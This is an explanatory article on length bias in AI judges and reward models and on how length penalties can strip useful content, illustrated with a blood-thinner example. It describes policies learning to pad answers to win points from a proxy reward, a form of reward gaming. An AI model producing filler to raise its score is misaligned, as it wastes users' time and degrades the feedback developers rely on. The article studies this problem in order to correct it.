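# Length bias or better answers? How correcting AI judges' preference for length can penalise completeness

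## What is length debiasing, and how can it punish a good answer?

Length debiasing means correcting an automated grader's preference for long answers. Chatbot developers use two kinds of grader. A judge is a language model that receives a question and either picks the better of two answers or gives a single answer a mark. A reward model is trained on past preferences to give each answer a numerical score. Both tend to favour longer answers, and chatbots trained on their verdicts can become long-winded as a result. Length bias is the part of this preference that would remain if the useful content of the answers stayed the same. The rest is justified, because some answers are longer only because they contain more of what the user asked for. A correction that cannot separate the two parts also penalises these more complete answers.

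Suppose a user asks about the side effects of a blood thinner. Answer A lists the common ones in 60 words but omits a dangerous interaction with ibuprofen. Answer B gives the same list and warns about ibuprofen, in 120 words. Answer C pads answer A to 120 words by restating the question and adding that everyone reacts differently to medicines. If a judge prefers both B and C to A, it is right to prefer B because of the ibuprofen warning, but its preference for C shows length bias because the extra words add no useful information.

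### From a preference to a trained model

This kind of training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". In the early work, people supplied the labels. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt and agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

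An AI judge, instructed by a prompt, replaces the contractor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reprints a well-known judge prompt from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation. The prompt includes instructions to consider depth and level of detail, among other things, and, a few lines later, not to let length influence the verdict. These instructions are hard to reconcile whenever adding detail makes an answer longer, as it does in answer B.

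A reward model learns from the same pairs but produces scores, and the usual bridge between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that answer y₁ wins against answer y₂ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

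where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the labels in the data come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Neither content nor length appears in that expression. If the longer answer won most of the pairs, then higher scores for long answers will tend to reduce the loss, whatever the labellers' reasons were.

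Suppose the reward model gives A one point, C two and B three (these numbers are invented). B then has an 88% probability of beating A, and C has a 73% probability. Sixty extra words alone add one point, and the ibuprofen warning adds another.

Developers can now train the chatbot, which the field calls the policy, in either of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The optimiser maximises

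$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

that is, the average score minus a charge for drifting away from the model that the policy started as. The KL divergence measures the drift between the policy π and the starting model π_ref, and β sets the price. The charge is there because a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from. It makes padding somewhat more expensive, but it does not stop the policy from collecting the extra point for 60 more words. To earn the point for the warning, the policy has to know about ibuprofen. To earn the point for length it only has to keep writing, and that works on almost any question. Lambert calls the reward signal a proxy at best, and lists length bias among the known difficulties of the method.

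The other way is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a way to do without the separate reward model. They showed that the policy that solves the problem above already implies a reward for each answer: β times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes the answer than the starting model did, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That common term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which leaves a loss that developers can compute from the pairs directly:

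$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

with y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more force where the implied reward has the pair in the wrong order. A pair with C as the chosen answer and A as the rejected one therefore trains the policy to pad. A pair with B chosen over A trains it to mention ibuprofen, and possibly to write at greater length in general, because the pair does not record which difference between the answers decided the matter.

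The grader is often much smaller than the policy, mainly because labelling is expensive. The InstructGPT team trained policies of up to 175 billion parameters with a reward model of 6 billion, which saved computation and avoided the instability they had seen when training larger reward models. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained a model of only 125 million parameters on pairs with human labels, had it label the remaining pairs, and used those labels to train policies of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters with DPO. These policies matched or beat those trained on human labels.

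*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) added a weight for the small model's confidence. A pair whose scores differ by d gets the weight 2σ(d) − 1, so near-ties hardly count. With the invented scores above, the pair of B over A would get a weight of 0.76 and the pair of C over A a weight of 0.46. That is the right order, but if the reward model gave a higher score for every extra word, more filler in C would raise the weight of its pair too. Both teams measured success mainly by the scores of another, pretrained reward model. If that model shares the small judge's preference for length, the results would mistake length for quality.

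### Three reasons why the longer answer wins

A longer answer may win because it has more useful content, as in the case of B. This is common. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) notes that more informative answers are usually longer. For the same reason, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) allowed in *A Long Way to Go*, a critical early study of length in RLHF, that it might be legitimate to optimise length.

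The user may also have wanted detail. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) separates "length-sensitive" questions, such as a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old, from "length-neutral" ones, such as what gives garlic its spice. People tend to want a fuller answer to the first kind and just the fact for the second. In the medicine case, someone just home with a first prescription may be glad of two sentences on what a worrying bruise looks like, while a nurse checking a chart would skip them. Whether those sentences are useful or padding depends on the reader, so nobody can tell from the answer alone.

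In the third case, C wins simply because the judge favours length. All three cases look the same in the data, where each appears as a pair with the longer answer labelled "chosen".

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges, all models from 2024 and 2025, on comparisons close to those in the three-answer example. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, with more elaboration but no new facts (C against A). In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was a copy that Soumik had cut to roughly 40% of its length (more or less B against A). Every judge picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Three of the five (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B) also leaned towards the padded answers, while GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter ones.

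So three of these judges behave like the one in the example, right about B and biased about C. The 25 cut answers alone could not have revealed this, because a program that counted words would have got them all right. They are probably also an easier test than the medicine question. A text that breaks off partway may look unfinished, but answer A reads like a complete reply, and a judge has to know about the interaction to notice that A leaves it out.

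### What a flat penalty does to the three answers

The simplest correction is to subtract a penalty for each word. For example, in *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every hundred tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The table applies a similar penalty to the invented scores. B and C are each 60 words longer than A, so the penalty for 60 words is what matters when comparing them with A.

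| Charge for 60 extra words | Chance that B beats A | Chance that C beats A | Chance that B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 point | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| 2 points | 50% | 27% | 73% |
| 3 points | 27% | 12% | 73% |

A one-point penalty is right. C then scores the same as A, as it should, and B still scores higher because of its warning. With a two-point penalty, the warning no longer adds anything to B's score, and with a three-point penalty, the corrected reward model gives a higher score to the answer that omits the warning.

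The last column never changes, because B and C have the same length and so receive the same penalty. A flat penalty cannot remove C's unearned point without also taking a point from B, so B gets the score it deserves only if the developer has chosen the right penalty. In this example, a developer could easily set the penalty at two points by mistake. Pairs like A and B would show that 60 more words go with two more points, and the developer might attribute the whole gap to length.

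### Two opposite errors

Leaving the bias in teaches the policy to add filler, and users get answers like C. The opposite error, overcorrection, removes quality along with the bias and teaches the policy to leave things out. The title of Bu and colleagues' paper refers to both errors.

Reward models in use can err towards either verbosity or concision. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones at their ordinary length, but often preferred the correct answer when it was verbose. Some newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, preferred concise wrong answers to correct ones.

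*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* combines the two errors into one score by taking a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is the preferred one and subtracting its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is. A positive score means the judge leans towards long answers, and a negative score means it leans towards short ones. A score of zero means only that the judge is wrong equally often on both kinds of pair, so a judge that picks answers by tossing a coin would also score zero.

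How much harm each error does depends on the question. In the medicine case, leaving the length bias uncorrected wastes some of the user's time, while penalising useful content may hide an interaction that could put the user in hospital. When a question has a one-word answer, a penalty can remove little useful content, so padding is the greater worry.

### Where developers can correct

Developers can intervene at four places, and each has its own way of mixing up B and C.

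They can change the labels by instructing the judge differently or by discarding and rebalancing pairs until longer answers no longer win more often than shorter ones. A rule that discards every pair in which the chosen answer is twice as long as the rejected one would discard both B over A and C over A.

Length debiasing methods can change the scores, as the flat penalty does, or the training objective. DPO has no separate score to subtract from, so the objective is the natural place for the correction. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes a variant called R-DPO, which adds a length term to the DPO loss, and observes that R-DPO and the score penalty both handle the difference in length by a rule of thumb.

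Finally, they can correct the evaluation instead of the training. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's answer to another's. A statistical adjustment can estimate what the win rate would be if length had no effect. This doesn't change the policy directly, but it can still affect what users get, because a developer who uses an overcorrected win rate to choose between two versions of a chatbot will tend to release the one that writes answers like A.

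## How much of the credit for long answers goes to length itself?

To set the right length penalty, a developer has to know how many of a long answer's extra points are for its length. This was easy to work out in the blood-thinner example because answer C had the content of A and the length of B, but real answers seldom come in such sets. Researchers have instead tried comparing answers of similar length, training models on length alone, and rewriting answers to be longer or shorter. Their estimates range from nearly all of the credit to none of it, partly because graders differ and partly because the content usually changes along with the length.

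### Sorting answers by length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained policies of 7 billion parameters, small by present standards, on three sets of preference pairs. The first, WebGPT, contains questions that need an answer of a paragraph or more, with preferences labelled by people. The second takes technical questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer websites and treats the answer with more upvotes as the preferred one. The third, RLCD, has no human labels. A language model wrote both answers to each prompt and was instructed, for example, to be unhelpful in one of them.

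Reinforcement learning raised the rewards on all three, and the answers grew. The average went from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 59 to 94 on RLCD and from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange. To see how much of the gain in reward came with the extra length, the team sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the scores before and after training within each bucket:

$$\text{gain within buckets} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{after},\,b} - \bar r_{\text{before},\,b}\big)$$

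Here r̄ is the average reward in bucket b, and n_b/N is the share of all the answers that fall into it.

Suppose that before training, 90% of answers are short and score 1.0, while the other 10% are long and score 2.0. The average is 1.1. After training, only 10% are short, 90% are long, and both kinds score 0.1 higher. The average is now 2.0. The total gain is 0.9 points, but someone who compares short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones would find a gain of just 0.1, or 11% of the total.

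In the real data, the share that remained within buckets was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange.

The WebGPT figure is based on little data, because the answers grew so much that few length buckets held answers from both before and after training. The team repeated the analysis with a policy trained under three times the KL penalty, which kept the answers at about 120 tokens. The share rose to 15%, but the total gain was only a quarter as large. The problem with the Stack Exchange figure is that the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length, so the policy had little room to increase its reward by writing more.

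Even with perfect data, this calculation would measure the share of the gain that came with longer answers, not the share caused by length bias. If training taught the policy to write answer B where it used to write answer A, the new answer would fall several length buckets higher, and the whole gain would count as a gain from length, including the point for the ibuprofen warning. So length bias could account for much less than the other 98% of the gain on WebGPT.

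### A reward for nothing but length

If the learned reward model adds so little beyond length, a developer might get much the same policy without it. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with a formula that looks only at the number of tokens:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The score is highest, at 1, when the answer is exactly the target length L, and falls as the answer gets longer or shorter. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack Exchange, all longer than the starting model's average answer. AlpacaFarm, a simulator that uses OpenAI models as a panel of annotators, then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per dataset. The team also had the starting model write eight answers to each prompt and entered the longest in the comparison. The table gives average lengths in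 tokens and win rates against the starting model.

| How the answers came about | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 tokens, 50% | 59 tokens, 50% | 203 tokens, 50% |
| Training on the learned reward | 230 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% | 257 tokens, 58% |
| Training on length alone | 118 tokens, 56% | 98 tokens, 64% | 252 tokens, 59% |
| Training on length alone, no KL charge | 167 tokens, 53% | 163 tokens, 51% | 248 tokens, 58% |
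| Longest of eight answers | 141 tokens, 48% | 117 tokens, 52% | 249 tokens, 57% |

Training on length alone did about as well as training on the learned reward on all three datasets. The simulated judge may favour long answers, as the team warns, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, answers chosen as the longest of eight were longer than those from the policy trained on length, yet they won only about half of their comparisons. A judge that only counted tokens would have given them a higher win rate than that policy's answers.

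So training on length seems to have changed what the policy wrote as well as how much. The team suspects that the KL penalty is responsible. It penalises text that the starting model would rarely produce, such as rambling and repetition, so a policy that has to write more may do better to add description. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD became even longer and the win rates dropped. Training a model to write more may well lead it to add useful content, in which case part of the 56% to 64% reflects better answers. The experiment had no human raters to judge how large that part was.

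In the WebGPT column, the learned reward added 130 tokens to the average answer and the length formula added only 18, but their win rates differ by just two points. The simulated judge gave hardly any credit for the other 112 tokens, which may have been padding.

The labels used to train these reward models favour longer answers only mildly. The longer answer was chosen in 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of the Stack Exchange pairs and 63.1% of the RLCD pairs. When the team tracked individual pairs through training, they found that the reward models gave both answers similar scores in most pairs. When the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually scored higher, even if the shorter one was labelled as better. Length is an easy pattern to learn, and a reward model that learns little else can end up relying on it far more than the labellers did.

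### Desirability and information mass

Singhal and colleagues treated length as one quantity. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, asked what a judge might see in it. They assume that the quality Q of an answer z to a prompt x, as a judge perceives it, has two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

D stands for desirability, the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and tone, but not on length. H stands for information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. The team measures H by conditional entropy, roughly how much of the text a reader could not have predicted from the prompt.

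Their judge, a GPT-4 model from November 2023, compared GPT-4's ordinary answers to the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, with answers the same model wrote under altered prompts. To vary desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant, the team asked for answers that were biased, illogical, self-contradictory, toxic or full of unrelated detail. All of these won well under half of their comparisons. When the prompt asked for logical answers, the win rate rose above 50%. The team also pasted each ordinary answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information, and these answers lost more often than they won.

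To test information mass, the team asked for either concise or detailed answers, with no other conditions. The concise answers won 16% of their comparisons with ordinary answers, and the detailed ones won 66%. Answers to a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together won 70%.

They also set word ranges for the answers. Answers averaging 146 words won 21% of the time against ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. The win rate was 47% at 355 words, 63% at 541 and 71% at 708, then fell to 67% at 913. Entropy kept rising throughout, so information mass cannot explain the final drop. Hu and colleagues attribute it to lower desirability, for example because very long answers become less consistent.

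Neither threefold repetition nor the last 200 words helped, so it is hard to believe that this judge simply preferred more words. But the results do not show that it rewarded only useful content, because entropy measures whether text is new, and useless text can be new. Answer C's remark that everyone reacts differently to medicines adds information mass, just as the ibuprofen warning does. The framework could treat the remark as a loss of desirability, but then someone has to decide that it is useless, and length debiasing has to settle that same question. Hu and colleagues also assume the sum of D and H and do not estimate how much each contributes to a verdict. Their work offers a reason why length wins but no percentage to compare with the 2%, 27% and 53%.

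### Do people prefer longer answers too?

The same team had 25 people repeat the main comparisons. All of them worked in the technology industry and knew language models well. Like the judge, they disliked the concise answers and liked the detailed ones:

| GPT-4's answers under a prompt asking for | Win rate with human raters | Win rate with the GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Concision | 11% | 16% |
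| Detail | 62% | 66% |
| Detail, relevance and logic | 67% | 70% |

If anything, people chose the concise answers less often than the judge did. Concise answers by Llama 3 70B also won less often with people (6%) than with the judge (11%). A developer who took human raters as the standard would find little to correct in the judge's preferences. But specialists reading somebody else's test questions may have more patience with detail than users who are waiting for an answer.

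Human raters did not always prefer longer answers. For an AlpacaEval prompt about whether a tweet is offensive, the GPT-4 judge picked an answer of more than 575 words, but the human raters preferred a much shorter one.

In a more searching test, *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising attorneys to assess drafts for 30 realistic tasks, such as analysing a court's order or making an indemnification clause more favourable to the client. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the drafts at three levels of quality, using prompts that asked for more or less depth, precision, completeness and so on. In direct comparisons, the lawyers preferred the draft from the higher level 66.9% of the time.

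The better drafts were usually also longer, so the team regenerated the weaker drafts to be longer than the better ones and had lawyers return to judge 300 of these reversed pairs. Suppose quality adds q to the better draft's win rate and being longer adds l. The better draft's advantage over chance in the original pairs is then q + l. If being shorter hurts it exactly as much as being longer helped, its advantage in the reversed pairs is q − l, and the two results can be solved for q and l. On this assumption, length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' original preference for the better drafts.

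Applied to the overall advantage of 17 points, that share would attribute 11 points to length and 6 to quality. The better draft would then win only about 45% of the time if the lengths were reversed.

Yang and colleagues warn against calling all of this bias. Good legal work often means dealing with exceptions and awkward details, which takes space, and the prompts asked for completeness among other qualities. A weaker draft that grows longer may also gain some content, and any credit for that content would be attributed to length. Like the WebGPT figure, the 66% therefore doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of whatever came with it.

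The evidence from medicine is more worrying. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared pairs of answers to clinical cases and found that the winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones but tended to score worse on safety-critical criteria. An answer about a blood thinner might be longer because it includes warnings, but extra length evidently did not guarantee safety in these comparisons. This is only a correlation, and other features of the answers may have driven the choices.

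In these studies, the human preference for length varies with the request. The lawyers' tasks called for thoroughness, and length helped a draft a great deal. The WebGPT labellers, who judged answers to general questions, chose the longer one only 55.7% of the time, and for the tweet a short answer was better. This fits Bu and colleagues' distinction between questions that call for a fuller answer and those that need only a fact. The evidence is rough, though, because the raters, answers and differences in length varied between studies.

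### Where people and AI judges part

AI judges usually stand in for human labellers, so one can ask whether they favour length more than humans do. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) first had GPT-4 compare answers that a single 7-billion-parameter model had written to three creative prompts, including requests for a travel blog about Hawaii and an email to a professor. GPT-4 preferred the longer answers, almost always when the difference in length was large. The strength of this preference varied from prompt to prompt, which makes it hard to correct with one formula. The team noted that the longer answers might also have been better.

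They therefore turned to a dataset of conversations that people had labelled for helpfulness. People tended to prefer longer answers there too. GPT-4 often agreed with them when they chose the longer answer, but much less often when they chose the shorter one. The bias score, calculated as in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

A judge can get a score like this without any bias, because human labels contain mistakes. Suppose the longer answer is better in 700 of 1,000 pairs, the labellers get a quarter of the pairs wrong regardless of length, and the judge is never wrong. The labellers prefer the longer answer in 600 pairs and are right in 525 of them, so the judge agrees with them 88% of the time. They prefer the shorter answer in the other 400 and are right in 225, so the judge agrees only 56% of the time. This gives the judge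 a bias score of 0.31.

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows the true rate of labelling errors in that dataset, but some of GPT-4's 0.328 probably comes from noisy labels. The difference between the two models is better evidence of bias. In this example, a judge that made random mistakes would have a lower score than the perfect judge, so GPT-3.5's higher score suggests that its mistakes favoured length.

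Later studies disagree about whether people or AI judges have the stronger preference for length. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study, people favoured the longer answer slightly more than the AI judges did. The judges chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words, possibly because models that are weak in a language produce gibberish when they write at length.

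Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found a difference in the opposite direction. They took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and had a language model rewrite the answers to be more verbose. Because a rewrite can change more than instructed, they then had the model reverse the change and used the result as the shorter answer, so that both answers in a pair had similar traces of rewriting. Three people, four reward models (2 to 27 billion parameters) and three large language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged each pair.

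The models chose the verbose version 60.1% of the time. The study also tested features such as vagueness, jargon and flattery, and the large language models departed furthest from the human majority on length and vagueness.

Rewriting an answer can also change its content. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The verbose one is clumsier, but it also mentions jogging and cycling and recommends at least 30 minutes a day, which some readers would find useful. These additions make the 60.1% harder to interpret. They matter less for the disagreement with people, who read the same pairs and could have rewarded the same additions.

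### Judges and reward models since 2025

Soumik's test of padded answers, described above, controls the content more tightly. Its bias score is the share of verdicts for the padded answer minus the share for the original. The score was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, against −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. If a judge never declared a tie, a score of +0.44 would mean that it chose the padded answer 72% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the padding, so Soumik cautions that the results may not apply to long-winded human writing.

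Another way to hold quality roughly constant is to look at pairs that raters called a tie. *AudioJudge* (2025) did this for models that judge spoken answers by listening to them. When two equally rated answers differed in length, every model in the study showed a significant preference for the longer one. This had little effect on the final ranking of chatbots, because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the preference did not help any particular chatbot. The same preference could matter more in training, where a policy can learn to produce whatever the judge prefers in close cases.

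*Play Favorites* (2025) compared each answer's length with the average for its prompt, to keep questions that need long answers from distorting the result. The AI judges' ratings still rose with length, both overall and on every dimension of quality. Extra content would more easily explain higher marks for completeness than higher marks on everything, so this pattern looks a little like bias. But different models wrote the answers, and if the stronger models also wrote more, their answers could have deserved the higher marks.

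### Do small judges favour length more than large ones?

Early comparisons suggested that larger judges are less biased towards length. Saito and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Zheng and colleagues lengthened lists by repeating some of their items. GPT-3.5 and the first Claude model rated the repetitive list above the original more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time. GPT-4 also showed less length bias than GPT-3.5 in Saito and colleagues' own test. But these models differ in much more than size. GPT-4 is later and generally more capable than GPT-3.5, and its advantage may have come from its training.

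Comparisons within one family of models are more informative, and the recent ones do not show the same trend. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheaper and faster of Soumik's two Gemini judges, had a weaker preference for padding than Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.24 against +0.40). With only 50 pairs, four verdicts moving from the shorter to the longer answer would be enough to produce that gap.

*One Bias After Another* tested two reward models from the same developer on school mathematics problems. They were built on Qwen language models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and both favoured concision. The smaller one preferred the correct answer 79% of the time when it was concise and 68% when it was verbose. The larger one was more accurate in both cases, at 85% and 71%, but verbosity reduced its accuracy slightly more. The older DeBERTa model mentioned earlier favoured verbosity, preferring the correct answer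 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% when it was verbose. In these results, the direction of the preference depended on the reward model, and the more than tenfold difference in size between the two Qwen-based models hardly changed its strength.

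## Why is the biased share so hard to estimate?

Most of the studies above could not isolate length bias because content changed along with length. To separate their effects, a developer has to know what score the judge would have given the same content in more or fewer words, but nobody has observed that score for an ordinary answer.

### How content and padding reach the score

The prompt comes first. It determines how much content a good answer needs, and it may set the length outright, as when a user asks for one sentence. It also affects padding, because an open-ended question leaves more room for it than a request for a date. Content and padding both add to the length of the answer. The score then depends on the content, which the grader should reward, and on the length if the grader is biased. This gives three paths:

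$$\text{content} \to \text{score} \qquad \text{content} \to \text{length} \to \text{score} \qquad \text{padding} \to \text{length} \to \text{score}$$

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) uses a similar diagram but also allows content and length to influence each other, since a writer who decides to write more may find more to say. Hu and colleagues likewise concluded that length raises the win rate mainly because longer answers contain more information.

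The total effect of adding a passage is the resulting change in the score, through all paths combined. The direct effect of length, which is the length bias, is the change in the score when the length changes but the useful content stays the same. In the blood-thinner example, the ibuprofen warning had a total effect of two points, and the direct effect of its 60 words was one point. A length penalty should remove only the direct effect.

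### What a regression on length measures

A small model with invented numbers shows how far apart these quantities can be. Let c be the amount of useful content in an answer and p the amount of padding, both in units of length and relative to the average answer to the same prompt. Suppose that c and p vary independently and that each has a variance of 1 (the variance measures how widely a quantity is spread). The length L and the judge's score S are

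$$L = c + p, \qquad S = c + 0.2L = 1.2c + 0.2p$$

A unit of padding adds 0.2 points to the score, so the direct effect of length is 0.2. A unit of content adds 1 point for the content itself and 0.2 for its length, so its total effect is 1.2.

The developer can see S and L but not c. The obvious step is to fit a straight line that predicts the score from the length. Its slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the length:

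$$\frac{\text{Cov}(S, L)}{\text{Var}(L)} = \frac{1.2 + 0.2}{1 + 1} = 0.7$$

This lies halfway between the direct effect and the total effect of adding content, because an extra unit of length in these data is, on average, half content and half padding. The correlation between score and length, which is 0.81 here, shows only how closely they move together and doesn't measure either effect.

If the developer takes 0.7 for the bias and subtracts it, the corrected score is

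$$S - 0.7L = 0.5c - 0.5p$$

The right correction, S − 0.2L, would have left exactly c. The regression instead removed half the credit for content and deducted half a point for each unit of padding, which should have no effect on the score.

This happens because length predicts content. Judging by length alone, an answer's expected content is 0.5L, and the slope of 0.7 is this 0.5 plus the true bias of 0.2, so subtracting 0.7L removes both the bias and the content expected from the length. The corrected score measures how much more content an answer has than is usual for its length. An answer with two extra units of content and two of padding therefore gets the same corrected score as the average answer, even though it tells the user more.

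The damage depends on how much padding varies. If its variance falls to 0.25, an extra unit of length is 80% content, the slope rises to 1.0, and the corrected score keeps only 0.2c. The table gives further cases. Its last two columns show how often the score ranks the answer with more content higher in a pair of randomly drawn answers, assuming that c and p follow bell curves.

| Variance of padding | Slope | Corrected score | Right order before correction | Right order after correction |
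|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.9c − 0.1p | 85% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8c − 0.2p | 90% | 85% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5c − 0.5p | 95% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.2c − 0.8p | 97% | 65% |

The correction does most harm where length tracks content best. In this model, it improves the ranking only if the variance of padding is more than six times that of content. The true penalty of 0.2 would give the right order every time in every row. A developer whose chatbot pads very little would therefore run the greatest risk with this method. That developer would also see the steepest slope, and might conclude that the grader was badly biased.

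After the correction, score and length are uncorrelated, but this does not prove that the correction succeeded. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set a stricter goal called counterfactual invariance, which means that an answer's score would stay the same if only its length changed. They could not test for this directly, because it is very hard to write a 50-word version of a 100-word answer that differs only in length. Instead, they required the score to be statistically independent of length. According to their causal diagram, every invariant reward model meets this condition, but meeting it does not guarantee invariance.

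However, their diagram treats length as a spurious factor. When content also adds length, requiring scores to be independent of length can rule out the correct score. In the model above, a perfect grader would give the score c, which doesn't change with padding but has a correlation of 0.71 with length. If padding has the same variance as content, the only weighted sums of c and p that are uncorrelated with length are multiples of c − p, such as the damaged score 0.5c − 0.5p. A developer who required independence would therefore reject the perfect grader and accept the overcorrected one.

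Comparing only answers of equal length avoids part of the problem. In the model, the difference in score between two such answers equals the difference in their content. But this comparison cannot show how B should rank against A, because B needs its extra words for the warning.

### When the prompt sets the length

So far the model has covered answers to a single prompt. Researchers often calculate a pooled correlation instead, which takes all answers to all prompts together. The within-prompt correlation is the correlation among answers to one prompt, averaged over prompts. The two can have opposite signs, as in these invented scores:

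| Prompt | Lengths in words | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| What gives garlic its spice? | 20, 40, 60 | 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 |
| What are the side effects of this blood thinner? | 200, 220, 240 | 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 |

Within each prompt, the reward model deducts half a point for every 20 extra words, so the correlation between length and score is −1. Across all six answers, the correlation is +0.84, because the medicine question needs longer answers and its answers happen to score higher. A line fitted to all six points rises by one point per 100 words. A developer who subtracted that slope would add a length penalty to a reward model that already penalises length too much.

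Preference data do not even determine the pooled correlation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the labels reveal only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so a developer could add a constant to every score for one prompt without changing any prediction. If every garlic answer gets two extra points, the pooled correlation in the table drops from +0.84 to −0.18, but the reward model still ranks the answers to each prompt in the same order. Lamparth and colleagues point out that such shifts change the regression slope used in many corrections too, but not the policy trained on the rewards. They also measured gaps between pooled and within-prompt correlations in real reward models.

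Comparing answers to the same prompt removes this distortion but does not isolate the direct effect. The slope of 0.7 in the worked example came from answers to one prompt.

The preference for length can also change with the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a reward that peaks at an ideal level of conciseness, which is higher for summaries than for creative writing. A single penalty based on the average over both tasks would be too harsh for creative writing or too lenient for summaries.

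Who asks the question may also matter. In another of their examples, medical experts ask specialised questions and like the detailed, jargon-filled answers they receive. Other users ask simpler questions and would not want that much detail. The data then contain few cases of a layperson judging a specialised answer, so a reward model has to extrapolate to predict what laypeople would prefer. Comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't help, because experts and laypeople label different kinds of prompts.

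Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a similar situation with two groups of simulated labellers, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. When each group saw only its own type of prompt during training, three reward models were all less than 55% accurate at predicting its preferences on the other group's prompts. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed the prompts between the groups. The same remedy should work for length, which the experiment did not test, because assigning prompts to labellers at random would show whether experts and laypeople value detail differently in the same answer.

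### Rewriting an answer to change its length

A developer can also produce the missing answer by asking a language model to shorten or lengthen an existing one without changing its content, and then compare the scores. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that corrects for some of the unwanted changes this rewriting introduces.

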